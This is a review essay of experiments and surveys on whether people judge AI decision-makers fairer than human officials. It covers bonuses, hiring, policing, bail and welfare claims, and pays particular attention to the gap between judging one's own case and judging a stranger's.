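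Choi and Chao explain this with *fairness heuristic theory*, which holds that people form a quick overall impression of fairness and use it to decide whether to cooperate with an organisation. On this account, people who gain have no reason to look beyond the result, but people who lose examine whoever made the decision and find less to suspect in an AI than in a manager.

The size of the loss may matter too. In two further experiments, participants imagined working for a transport company and causing a crash while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. The company imposed no penalty, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. The AI gained acceptance by seeming fairer than the manager only when participants were dismissed. Choi and Chao found this among 248 Americans and again among 638 people elsewhere, mostly in Europe and Africa. Suspension is also a loss, but a driver who feared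 dismissal might be relieved to be suspended instead.

These acceptance results come from mediation analyses and cover only the part of the effect that passes through perceived fairness. An AI could gain some acceptance by seeming fair and lose as much by seeming cold, so the results don't show that people accept more refusals from an AI overall.

In one experiment, 218 students faced a real but small setback. They practised clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen, and either an AI or a research assistant supposedly assessed them. All were then told that their practice round was unsatisfactory and that they would do five more. Students thought the AI was fairer than the assistant, and those who thought their assessor fairer scored higher in the final round. Choi and Chao take this as a sign that fair treatment kept students engaged. But the students rated fairness after the final round,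 so a good score may have improved their opinion of the assessor.

### No feelings and no favourites

Both the applicants who avoided the AI and the losers who excused it believed that it was impartial. This belief is also common outside these experiments. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey that Choi and Chao cite, 48% of respondents thought that AI would make hiring more equal and 15% were sceptical.

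Choi and Chao used the dot-clicking experiment to look for the source of the belief. Students saw the AI as more objective and less emotional than the research assistant. Both qualities were linked to seeming fair, but only the lack of emotion also helped explain students' final scores. That makes sense for a refused bonus, since a manager might be angry with an employee or fond of her rival, and few people would suspect an AI of either.

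Choi and Chao asked 1,092 people to imagine that a manager or an AI had refused them a bonus. Some of those with an AI also read a paragraph explaining that AI trained on managers' decisions can learn the managers' biases. Participants rated the AI as fairer than the manager when this paragraph was left out, but Choi and Chao report no significant difference when it was included. They conclude that reminding people of AI bias weakens the AI's advantage.

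The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. Their analysis compares each group with the average of all three groups rather than with the manager. The published coefficients (0.14 for the AI and 0.01 for the AI with the reminder) imply that the AI scored about 0.29 points above the manager without the reminder and 0.16 points above with it. The reminder therefore removed 0.13 points, a little under half of the AI's advantage, and that reduction could be due to chance.

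A general warning may matter less than knowing who built the system. Claudy and colleagues suggest that trust in an AI's impartiality may depend on trust in the people who calibrate it. Wang and colleagues' Mechanical Turk results fit this suggestion. Unequal error rates lowered the algorithm's rating by about a point more when an outside company had built it than when the organisation's own computer scientists had. They also lowered it by about half a point more when the organisation published details of how the algorithm worked, perhaps because openness raised workers' expectations.

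A lack of emotion can also count against an AI. In two experiments in Yalcin's 2022 dissertation, *Consumers in the Age of AI*, people trusted algorithmic judges less than human ones, especially in emotionally complex cases. The applicant who relied on charm had a similar objection. People may hope before a decision that a human judge's feelings will help them, then suspect after a refusal that those feelings hurt them.

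### Where the results conflict

Like Choi and Chao, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Thumbs Up or Down*, compared acceptances and rejections by humans and algorithms, but they found a different pattern. Contrary to managers' predictions, consumers across ten studies reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human, and this difference was smaller for rejections.

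Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explains the result in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?*. People like to credit good news to their own merits, and they find this easier when a person made the decision. When the news is bad, they blame the decision-maker, whether human or algorithm. In one study, a country club accepted every participant's application. Participants felt better about the club when a real person named Sam had reviewed the application than when a robot had. They felt about as good when the reviewer was an algorithm with a cartoon face and the name Sam as when it was the real person. Puntoni finds this slightly ironic, because approval from an unbiased judge ought to be the greater compliment.

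Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues found in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures* that people in the role of job applicants thought hiring by algorithm was less fair than hiring by humans, whether or not the outcome favoured them.

| | What people judged | After good news | After bad news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Mainly the company | Human ahead | Smaller difference or none |
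| Choi and Chao | Fairness of the decider | No clear difference | AI ahead |
| Lavanchy and colleagues | Fairness of the hiring process | Human ahead | Human ahead |

Yalcin and colleagues and Choi and Chao both found that the AI compares better with the human after bad news than after good news. They differ on the AI's baseline relative to the human, possibly because people judged different things. Someone rating a decider's impartiality is considering a quality that people readily credit to AI, while someone saying how she feels about a club may think of warmth and recognition instead. A rejected applicant could easily believe that an algorithm treated her more fairly than a person would have, and still resent the company just as much.

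Choi and Chao have another explanation. They point out that the consumers in the earlier research wanted something new, such as a membership, while their own participants already belonged to an organisation and had something to lose. People may care who grants a gain they hope for or inflicts a loss they fear. This is plausible, but Choi and Chao did not test it, and it fits their own experiments loosely because most people would call a bonus or an intern's job offer a gain.

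The presence of a rival might matter more. In the disputes over credit and bonuses, the participant was competing with a colleague, so a manager could have taken sides. An applicant to a country club sees no rival the reviewer might favor. But rivalry can't explain the result for the driver who crashed, because nobody else stood to benefit from the dismissal.

None of this explains why Lavanchy and colleagues' applicants preferred the human even after bad news, though they judged fairness, as Choi and Chao's participants did. Lavanchy and colleagues tentatively attribute the resistance to uniqueness neglect, the worry that an AI will overlook what is distinctive about a person. Choi and Chao's early scenarios addressed this worry by saying that the AI would consider the participant's past behaviour at work, which may partly explain the different results. But their experiment with the bias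 reminder left out this assurance, and participants still judged the AI fairer than the manager. The hiring context may explain the remaining difference, because applicants want an employer to notice their promise, while an employee in a dispute may mostly want the company to apply its rules evenly.

If Choi and Chao are right about disputes, people's average opinion of an AI that makes decisions about them depends on how often it refuses them. In the bonus experiment, the AI's average advantage over the manager would be 0.53*r* − 0.31(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of people refused, so the AI would come out ahead only when *r* is above about 37%. With the students' ratings, the threshold is about 24%. Both thresholds are rough, because the manager's small lead after good news could be chance. But they illustrate how the same AI could seem less fair than a manager at a company that refuses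 few people and fairer at one that refuses many.

The self-other gap, G, should fall as a welfare office refuses more claims, if refusals make people relatively more favourable to AI in their own case and observers' opinions stay the same. A survey that reached only successful claimants would then overstate G. We can't estimate G from these experiments because none of them asked people to judge a stranger's bonus or job application in the same way as their own.

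## Decisions about one's own group

The claimant's neighbour has no claim of her own, but several people on her street do. Suppose she and they belong to the same ethnic minority, and she has heard of caseworkers who treat its members with suspicion. She may like the idea of an AI deciding the claims because it has no existing opinion of the people on her street, but she may also worry that it might have learned from those same caseworkers' past decisions.

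The neighbour has grounds for both reactions. Officials can be prejudiced, but *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of algorithms that discriminated against women in hiring and disproportionately denied benefits to ethnic minorities. Let *b*<sub>H</sub> be the disadvantage she expects her group to suffer from the human decision-maker, and *b*<sub>A</sub> the disadvantage she expects from the AI. The AI offers her a refuge from prejudice if *b*<sub>H</sub> is larger, but is a new source of it if *b*<sub>A</sub> is larger. If the caseworker belongs to her own group, *b*<sub>H</sub> may be close to zero, or even negative, meaning that she expects an advantage.

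People who see AI as a refuge have a reason to prefer it for their own group's claims that does not apply to other people's claims. Other things being equal, G, the group version of the self-other gap, should therefore be negative for them and positive for people who see AI as a carrier of prejudice.

### AI as a refuge from prejudice

Black and low-income people are more likely to die from many diseases. Algorithms might reduce this inequality, but people generally dislike letting them make moral decisions about patients. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, which used the Covid-19 pandemic as its setting, Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) found that the threat of racial and economic inequality made people more favourable to algorithms. According to Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, the effect was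 particularly strong among minorities. The refuge idea predicts this, because a reminder of inequality should raise *b*<sub>H</sub> most for the groups that suffer from it.

People's beliefs about the causes of inequality also seem to affect their acceptance of algorithms. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports seven experiments with 961 people in total, on topics including healthcare and recruitment. People who attributed inequality to external causes became more favourable to decisions by algorithm, perhaps because they suspected that the people in charge were among those causes. But both rich and poor people can hold this view of inequality, so the result may reflect a general wish for impartial treatment more than a wish to protect one's own group.

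Policing gives a clearer case of a group seeking refuge. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao and Wright, 2022) describes a study by Miller and Keiser in which Black citizens tended to view automated traffic ticketing more favourably than ticketing by police officers, while white citizens did not. Relations between Black Americans and the police have long been hostile, so *b*<sub>H</sub> should be unusually large in this case.

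Hiring looks different in a Pew Research Center survey reported by Capital B, a news organisation. The survey asked Americans who see racial bias in hiring as a problem whether AI could help. Among Black respondents, 47% thought it would, compared with 54% of white and Hispanic respondents and 64% of Asian Americans. Black Americans were also the most likely to think that AI would make matters worse (20%, against 13% of all adults). They are more likely than others to call racial bias at work a major problem, so they presumably expect a large *b*<sub>H</sub>, but they must expect a large *b*<sub>A</sub> as well. Even so, more than twice as many of them thought AI would help as thought it would make matters worse.

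Reminding people of an algorithm's bias can reverse the effect that Bigman and colleagues found. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang asked American parents how schools should allocate scarce resources. Parents rated algorithms as fairer than alternatives such as lotteries, administrative rules and professional judgment. After parents read about algorithmic bias, those whom it would hurt most opposed algorithms most strongly. Disadvantaged people may therefore favour or oppose an algorithm depending on which bias they have just heard about. Without such a warning, they may not notice the algorithm's bias. In experiments by Bonezzi and Ostinelli, summarised by Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to recognise a racial or gender disparity when it was produced by an algorithm rather than a human.

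All these studies draw on prejudices that people already know about. Chugunova and Luhan (*Ruled by robots*, 2024) instead created new groups in an online experiment, almost entirely with students. Participants first said which of two paintings they preferred, a trivial choice that can be enough to make people favour those who chose alike. They then earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (an intelligence-test puzzle). 192 participants each chose, in six pairings, whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's earnings. The person had no stake in the result, and the algorithm was based on what 506 people in an earlier survey had considered fair.

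| What participants knew | Chose the algorithm |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody's painting | 63.3% |
| The human shared their taste, but not their partner's | 63.4% |
| The human shared their partner's taste, but not theirs | 64.6% |

A clear majority of participants in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment wanted the algorithm, but the chance of favouritism did not affect their choice. They did notice it, since revealing people's taste in paintings lowered their ratings of the decisions' fairness by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. In the experiments of Claudy and colleagues, by contrast, support for the AI more than doubled when the human was openly biased against the participant instead of in their favour. A shared taste in painting is a much weaker reason to expect unfairness, and Chugunova and Luhan's human deciders in fact showed no favouritism. Their experiment therefore rules out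 fear of bias as the reason most of its participants wanted the algorithm, but it is weak evidence about groups that officials have long mistreated.

Their participants were also inconsistent, which makes it hard to say whether they accepted the algorithm. They preferred it beforehand but afterwards rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer, even after the researchers accounted for what each decision had given them. This was partly because participants strongly disliked decisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness, whoever made them. The algorithm handled each type of token separately, so 13% of its decisions were of this kind, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. Participants still rated human decisions slightly fairer after the researchers accounted for this too.

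### Officials from one's own group

The human alternatives to AI discussed so far have been strangers of no particular background or members of a distrusted profession. Many minority claimants would face a different choice if the welfare office hired people from their own community. Political scientists call it *symbolic representation* when people trust an office more because its staff share their background, even if its policies stay the same. Gaozhao and Wright cite research by Riccucci and colleagues in which Black citizens thought better of a police department that had more Black officers, even when it performed worse and faced more complaints. An AI has no race or gender, so it cannot gain trust this way.

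Gaozhao and Wright ran a conjoint experiment on 970 Americans in October 2020. Respondents imagined that they had applied for welfare and that a reviewer would check whether their application was complete and eligible. They chose one reviewer from each of three pairs. The reviewers were officials or algorithms with varying training, and the officials also varied in race (Black, white or Hispanic) and gender.

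Overall, respondents were 10.3 percentage points more likely to choose an official than an algorithm, and the official they liked best was a Black woman. Five or six years of training raised a reviewer's chances of being chosen by 29.8 points, almost three times as much. Black respondents preferred a Black official to a white one by 10.9 points and to a Hispanic one by 15 points, while white respondents showed no clear preference for their own group.

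Gaozhao and Wright predicted that minorities would choose the AI over an official from another group. To test this, they looked only at the choices in which a Black respondent saw one official and one algorithm.

| Black respondents choosing between an official and an algorithm | Preference for the official | Choices | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black official | 30.1 points | 62 | 56 |
| Official of another race | 10.5 points | 103 | 84 |

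The preference for a Black official over an AI is unlikely to be due to chance, but the preference for officials of other races could be. Gaozhao and Wright conclude that Black people value an official of their own race over an AI, but have no clear preference between an AI and an official of another race. That is a fair description, but "no clear preference" does not mean "no preference". The sample is so small that the second figure is compatible with anything from a 10-point preference for the AI to a 31-point preference for the official. The difference between the two rows could also be due to chance. The results are consistent with the idea that representation matters, but they don't show that a Black claimant is indifferent between an AI and a white caseworker.

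The abstract also extends the finding to "racially minoritized citizens", which is too broad. Black respondents preferred officials to algorithms by 16.6 points and white respondents by 11.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The remaining 154 respondents, who were Asian, Hispanic, Native American or of mixed background, preferred the algorithm by 5.3 points, which could also be due to chance. One possible reason is that every official in the experiment was Black, white or Hispanic, so for the 93 Asian and Native American respondents, the alternative to the algorithm was always an official of another race.

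Gender had a different effect. Women preferred female officials to male ones by 7.6 points, but the official's gender made little difference to their choice between an official and an algorithm. Women may not expect a male welfare officer to treat their applications worse, at least when he is only checking paperwork.

The odds that respondents thought a reviewer likely to apply equity were 38% higher for officials than for algorithms, but respondents saw no difference in how consistently the two would apply the rules. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the belief in AI's impartiality found in the experiments on hiring and bonuses. "Equity" may have suggested attention to people's different circumstances, which an impartial reviewer could lack. The experiment varied the official's group but left the applicant's group unclear. The instructions asked respondents to imagine their own application,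 but the question was about who should review "social welfare applications" in general.

### When the algorithm puts one's own group at a disadvantage

In August 2022, Kim and colleagues asked 604 Americans (442 white people and 162 people of colour) to think of a friend of a different race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which an automated system treated either them or their friend worse. For example, a banking website charged one of them higher interest, or an airport kiosk sent one of them to an immigration officer. For half the participants, the person treated worse was always themselves, and for the other half it was always the friend.

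| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | White, self loses | White, friend loses | Person of colour, self loses | Person of colour, friend loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome is fair | 3.14 | 3.09 | 2.83 | 3.31 |
| Trust in the system | 2.84 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 2.89 |
| Outcome is questionable | 4.69 | 5.37 | 5.36 | 4.89 |
| Likely in everyday life | 3.50 | 4.32 | 4.07 | 3.96 |

People of colour thought the outcomes were less fair and trusted the systems less when they lost than when their friend did. Kim and colleagues report the opposite pattern for white participants. The pattern did reverse for trust, which was higher when they lost, and for how questionable the outcome seemed. But white participants' fairness ratings barely differed, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .645).

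The pattern among white people needs explaining, because losing usually makes people harsher. Wang and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers thought much less of an algorithm that had decided against them. Kindness towards friends can't fully explain the pattern, since people of colour were also thinking of friends and reacted more strongly to their own losses.

The race of the person who lost is a better starting point for an explanation. All the white participants had chosen a friend of colour, so the second and third columns of the table both describe an algorithm that harms a person of colour. The two columns are nearly identical on trust (2.57 and 2.49) and on how questionable the outcome was (5.37 and 5.36). White participants and participants of colour may have agreed that an algorithm is worse when it adds to an existing injustice. But this can't explain everything. More than 40% of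 the participants of colour had chosen a friend who was also not white, and they too reacted more negatively when they lost themselves, though perhaps less strongly than those with a white friend. Some of their reaction must have come from being the loser, or from loyalty to their particular group.

White participants also thought their own losses were less likely to happen in real life. A white applicant who gets a worse interest rate than her Black friend may assume that the bank knows something about her credit record. If the friend gets the worse rate, she may immediately think of race. That would explain why she trusts the system more when she gets the worse rate herself. Among people of colour, however, trust fell without any clear difference in how likely they thought the two outcomes were. Kim and colleagues do not report whether the white participants who found their own loss least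 likely also trusted the system most, which would be a useful test of this explanation.

Embarrassment may also have affected the answers. Participants had just chosen a friend of another race, so they could probably guess what the experiment was about, and a white participant might hesitate to complain about losing to a friend of colour. Consistent with this, white participants were clearly less willing to call an outcome "problematic" or "questionable" when they lost, while their reported emotions changed little. But sincere concern about racism could produce the same answers. The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret because participants rated how fair the outcome was "for you". A white participant whose friend had lost might have disapproved of the outcome and still considered it fair to herself.

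Kim and colleagues had no human decision-maker for comparison, so these figures don't show whether people object more to an AI's bias than to a person's. Among people of colour, trust in the automated system was 0.40 points lower when they lost, but their trust in a human loan officer could have fallen by more or less than that. If it had fallen by 0.80 points, G would be 0.40 − 0.80, or −0.40, and the AI would be relatively more acceptable in their own case. If it had fallen by only 0.10 points, G would be 0.30.

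### Fewer people harmed or a smaller gap between groups

People who know that an algorithm treats their group worse than another might still want it if it treats them better than the current officials do. Some invented figures for defendants jailed before trial show how the two concerns can conflict:

| Invented figures, per 1,000 defendants | Black defendants jailed | White defendants jailed | Ratio |
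| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Algorithm A | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Algorithm B | 95 | 95 | 1 |

Algorithm A increases the relative disparity but keeps 40 more Black defendants out of jail. Algorithm B removes the disparity, mostly by jailing more white defendants. A rule that banned any algorithm with a disparity would forbid A and allow B.

*Net versus relative impacts in public policy automation* reports two conjoint experiments with 973 Black Americans, one on pre-trial detention and the other on traffic-camera tickets. The researchers randomly varied both the disparity between groups and the overall effect on the number of people jailed or fined. Respondents were willing to tolerate some disparity in exchange for certain net improvements for their community.

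This weakens the objection, often raised by outsiders on a minority's behalf, that evidence of bias should be enough to rule out an AI system. Respondents seem to have compared the algorithm with how their community is treated now, much as the neighbour compares *b*<sub>A</sub> with *b*<sub>H</sub>. But people may tolerate a disparity in return for fewer arrests or fines while still thinking it unfair and resenting the lack of a third option.

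*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* examined online advertising that encourages people to apply for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Advertising where each enrolment is cheapest may reach too few Spanish speakers. A national survey found broad support for reaching them in proportion, even if fewer people enrolled overall. Respondents in both this study and the jail study supported the option that did more for a disadvantaged group, so the two samples may not disagree. The results could also mean that outsiders care more about equal shares, while members of a disadvantaged group care more about how many of their own people benefit. But food assistance and jail are very different, and the disadvantaged group stood to gain from equal shares in the advertising case.

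### Algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups

An algorithm could also be designed to correct for past discrimination. Lima and colleagues call such systems *affirmative algorithms* and studied opinions of them in two experiments with 1,193 Americans. One experiment was about an algorithm that helps companies decide whom to interview, and the other was about one that helps courts decide whom to release on bail. Some participants read that the algorithm favoured groups that had suffered discrimination, some that it favoured groups that had been privileged, and some that it treated similar people equally whatever their group. A control group read nothing about how it treated different groups. Everyone then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

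Across political views, races and genders, people liked the algorithm that treated everyone equally and rejected the discriminatory one, which favoured the privileged. They disagreed about the affirmative algorithm, by politics in the hiring experiment and by race in the bail experiment. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as the equal-treatment algorithm, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the discriminatory one. White and non-white participants did not differ detectably. In bail decisions, non-white participants liked the affirmative algorithm about as much as the equal-treatment one, while white participants disliked it about as much as the discriminatory one. The political differences in the bail experiment were too small to be conclusive.

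The racial split appeared in decisions about releasing defendants, where white people had less to lose, because releasing one defendant doesn't keep another in jail. If people were acting on their own group's interest alone, the split should have been sharper in hiring, where candidates compete for the same job and preferring one group directly disadvantages another. Women were also no more supportive than men of the affirmative algorithm in either experiment.

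Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree because they have different ideas about who has been wronged. The descriptions did not name any groups, so participants had to decide for themselves which groups were meant. Asked afterwards which groups were historically marginalised in their country, 81.6% mentioned racial minorities. Liberals named more groups than conservatives did. White participants were less likely than others to mention racial minorities in the bail experiment, but not in the hiring experiment. Views of the algorithm likewise split by race only in the bail experiment. Participants also mentioned women and LGBTQ+ people more often in the hiring experiment than in the bail experiment. A white woman could therefore have thought the affirmative hiring algorithm would benefit her, which would reduce any difference by race.

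The match is suggestive, but it is between groups, and Lima and colleagues do not report whether the individuals who named more marginalised groups were the ones who supported the affirmative algorithm. Beliefs about injustice were also hard to change. Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that certain groups had long suffered discrimination in hiring or bail decisions, but this made no detectable difference to their opinion of any algorithm.

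In the bail experiment, white people didn't tend to approve of affirmative algorithms. This suggests that the white participants who trusted an algorithm more when it favoured a friend of colour over them weren't endorsing a correction of past injustice. White people may object to an announced policy of favouring other groups but not mind a single unexplained loss, which they don't have to attribute to race.

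Like the experiment by Kim and colleagues, this study did not compare the algorithm with a human official applying the same policies. Earlier research found similar divisions by race and politics over affirmative action carried out by people, so participants may have disagreed about the policy rather than about letting an algorithm apply it.

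## Decisions about strangers

A taxpayer who will never claim benefits loses nothing if the welfare office's AI wrongly refuses someone else's claim, and she may gain if the AI costs less than caseworkers. People like her far outnumber claimants, so their opinions dominate any national poll about the system.

### What claimants and non-claimants accept

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) compared welfare claimants with non-claimants in three studies of 3,249 people in the US and the UK. AI's main attraction in welfare offices is speed, but some systems have wrongly refused claimants or accused them of fraud. The researchers therefore asked how many extra mistakes people would accept for a shorter wait.

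A survey in February 2022 covered 987 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were receiving benefits. Participants read that public servants took eight weeks on average to decide an application. An AI program would take one to six weeks less, but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more applications. For each of the 36 combinations of time saved and added errors, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half, chosen at random, answered from their own position as claimant or taxpayer, and the rest answered from the other position. Claimants read "You are applying for a social benefit", while taxpayers read that someone else in their city was applying.

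The second study, in September 2022, asked 1,462 people in the UK, nearly half of them recipients, about Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households. The normal wait was four weeks. The AI shortened it by up to three weeks but made up to 20% more wrongful rejections. When the AI was no faster and no less accurate than a public servant, the average rating was 45.4, a slight preference for the human.

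Americans answering from their own position were willing to accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, compared with 5 points in the UK. Normal waits differed between the two countries, and the rates are closer when the time saved is measured as a share of the wait. To cut the wait by a quarter, respondents would accept an increase of about 4.8 points in the US and 5 in the UK.

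Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. Their ratings averaged 5.9 points lower in the US and 5.7 points lower in the UK, and they were lower for every combination of speed and accuracy. The gap is small compared with the differences between individuals. When the AI and the public servant performed equally well, UK ratings had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so many claimants must have been more open to the AI than the typical non-claimant.

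In the US, the gap reached about 13 points when the AI was slightly faster and made a few more mistakes. This may be because hardly anyone wanted an AI that made many more mistakes, so opinions could not differ much in that case.

A right of appeal did not close the gap. Some British participants read that claimants could appeal to a public servant, and they believed it, but it made no significant difference to their ratings (p = .21). According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the research, the possibility of appeal slightly increased trust, but the research article reports no such effect. By contrast, in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025), people found government algorithms more acceptable when they came with explanations, notices, hearings and human involvement. These results may be compatible, because a notice or hearing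 can prevent a wrongful refusal, while an appeal only corrects one afterwards, when the claimant may already have missed a rent payment.

### Being a claimant and imagining it

Dong and colleagues treated people's answers from the other group's position as predictions of that group's answers. In the US, non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of the AI by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' acceptance by 4.8. In the UK, participants earned an extra 3 pence for each prediction within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' acceptance by 4.2 points. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' acceptance by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

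Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. The British results support this more strongly than the American ones, where the two groups made errors of similar size. The payment, at most 60 pence, was also too small to rule out carelessness.

The researchers found no credible evidence that British non-claimants predicted better if they knew current claimants, had claimed other benefits themselves or expected to claim soon. Non-claimants with closer ties to the benefits system may therefore misjudge claimants about as badly as other non-claimants do.

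The headline gaps of 5.9 and 5.7 points compare claimants judging their own applications with non-claimants judging someone else's, so they combine the effects of who is answering and whose application it is. The predictions let us roughly separate the two. The table below is calculated from the reported gaps, with claimants' ratings of AI for their own applications set to zero. For example, the value for American claimants in the taxpayer's position is 1.1 (5.9 − 4.8).

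| Calculated from the reported gaps, in points | US | UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants, own application | 0 | 0 |
| Claimants taking the taxpayer's place | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Non-claimants taking the claimant's place | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Non-claimants, someone else's application | 5.9 | 5.7 |

In the US, ratings depended much more on who was answering than on whose application it was. Non-claimants' ratings were 6.4 points higher than claimants' when both answered as applicants and 4.8 points higher when both answered as taxpayers, an average of 5.6. Judging a stranger's application instead of their own raised claimants' ratings by 1.1 points and lowered non-claimants' by 0.5, an average rise of 0.3. The two averages add up to the full 5.9-point gap between claimants answering as applicants and non-claimants answering as taxpayers. The same calculation for the UK gives 2.55 points for who was answering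 and 3.15 for whose application it was.

American non-claimants thus gave almost the same ratings whether the applicant was a stranger or they imagined applying themselves. Imagining a claim did not make them as wary as real claimants, who have dealt with welfare offices and many of whom would struggle if they were wrongly refused. Claimants also have some reason to be suspicious of these systems. The Max Planck Society describes one that Amsterdam suspended after it disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. A one-line instruction to imagine applying conveys little of this. But claimants also differ from other people in income and much else, so the difference between the groups may not come from claiming itself.

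Because people choose between an AI and a human on this scale, the table also gives rough values of G, the self-other gap. G is −0.5 in the US and 1.5 in the UK for non-claimants, and 1.1 in the US and 4.8 in the UK for claimants. These values show little sign that taxpayers want AI for claimants and a caseworker for themselves.

These values are uncertain, especially for the US, where only about 95 claimants took the taxpayer's position. The published margin of error puts their average between 3.3 points below and 5.4 points above claimants' ratings for their own applications. The British figure of 4.8 falls inside that range, so the difference between the countries may be due to chance. The range is also too narrow, because it ignores the uncertainty in the other group's average.

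A more basic problem is that a prediction of another group's answer isn't a preference. Suppose a British non-claimant has savings and would wait four weeks for a caseworker if she had to claim, so her own rating as an applicant might be 40. But she assumes that real claimants need the money urgently and will take the faster option, so she answers 55 to earn her 3 pence. Her answer reflects a mistaken belief about claimants, not what she would want in their place. A claimant who predicts that taxpayers will accept the AI also may not accept it herself for another claimant.

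The American participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and the question asked which decider they preferred. Some may have reported what they would want if they were applying. If so, the 6.4 points are partly a real difference in preferences, and calling them an overestimate is misleading. To measure G properly, researchers would have to ask claimants what they want for another claimant and non-claimants what they would want for themselves, without rewarding either group for guessing.

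Being subject to an AI may not be enough to make people warier. Margalit and Raviv, in the *British Journal of Political Science*, followed more than 1,500 workers who were randomly assigned to receive tasks from a human or an AI "boss". Having an AI boss affected the workers' performance but not their attitudes to AI in public decisions. Information about the technology changed their attitudes, even when it contradicted their own experience. If claimants resemble these workers, their wariness may come more from what they know or believe about welfare systems than from having been processed by one. But a disappointing work task is a much milder experience than having a benefit stopped.

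### How much speed is worth

The third study by Dong and colleagues, in December 2024, suggests that caring more about wrongful refusals is not why claimants are warier. In this conjoint experiment, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between two AI programs 30 times. They read that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of applications. Each program cut the wait by up to half and raised the rate of wrongful rejections by up to half, to a maximum of 45%.

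| Effect on the chance of choosing a program, in percentage points | Claimants | Non-claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait 10% shorter | +1 | +6 |
| Wait 50% shorter | +11 | +19 |
| 10% more wrongful rejections | −12 | −11 |
| 50% more wrongful rejections | −58 | −64 |

Claimants and non-claimants both cared far more about accuracy than about speed. They differed mainly on speed, which claimants gave about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Claimants also gave accuracy 9.1% less weight overall, and non-claimants reacted slightly more strongly to large losses of accuracy, even though other people would suffer from the mistakes. Careless answers from claimants can't explain this pattern, because carelessness would have reduced the weight of both features by a similar proportion.

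It is not obvious why people waiting for money would care less about getting it quickly. They may doubt the promised time savings, or they may have been thinking about something the experiment didn't vary, such as being able to explain their circumstances to someone. Dong and colleagues also suspect that claimants have priorities that non-claimants don't recognise.

The AI's advantage in the first two studies was speed, so people who value speed less would rate it lower even if they had nothing against AI. This could explain part of the gap between claimants and non-claimants, but probably not most of it, because the American gap was widest when the AI saved little time. The conjoint experiment can't settle the matter because both options were AI programs. It shows which AI people prefer, but not whether they would rather have a human.

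Each group also misjudged the other's priorities. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed by 8.2 percentage points and about accuracy by 4.9 points. Claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy by 8.0 points, but did not detectably misjudge how much they cared about speed. The non-claimants' mistake about speed seems well meant, since they apparently pictured someone who needs the money immediately. An official who made the same assumption might introduce a fast but error-prone system, believing claimants wanted it.

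### Help and punishment

A taxpayer might feel differently about an AI that decides welfare claims than about one that decides who goes to prison or where refugees will live. In *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, the political scientist Shir Raviv used experiments in a national US survey to look for general rules behind such differences. Respondents accepted algorithms more readily for decisions meant to assist people than for decisions meant to sanction them, and more readily for judgments about groups than about individuals.

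The preference for judging collectives fits uniqueness neglect, because an algorithm that predicts how many people in a district will need help has no individual case to overlook. The difference between assisting and sanctioning is harder to interpret. Wrongly punishing someone may seem worse than wrongly helping someone, whoever makes the mistake, and people may also be uneasy about punishment by human officials.

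*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) suggests that opposition to sanctions by algorithm also depends on who expects to face them. In this Pennsylvania county, 7% of white respondents strongly disagreed with using algorithms in criminal justice, compared with 17% to 21% in the non-white groups. For social services, the figures were 6% and 11% to 13%. Opposition was higher for criminal justice in every group, but the increase was larger among non-white respondents. The questions did not offer a human alternative, so some respondents may simply distrust the courts.

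Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) found in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* that ratings of the human decision-maker can affect how an algorithm compares. They used three short scenarios. In one, the police predicted where violent assaults would happen and searched everyone in a small area for weapons. In another, a school chose applicants who were likely to graduate. In the third, an immigration authority sent refugees to places where they were likely to find work. Each of the 1,598 participants, all American online workers, read all three scenarios with the same kind of decider: a human, an algorithm that nobody could overrule, or a human with an algorithm's help. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the decision.

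| Average fairness rating | Human alone | Algorithm alone | Algorithm minus human | Human who always checks the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police searches | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| School admissions | 5.2 | 4.7 | −0.5 | 5.3 |
| Refugee placement | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.3 | 5.3 |

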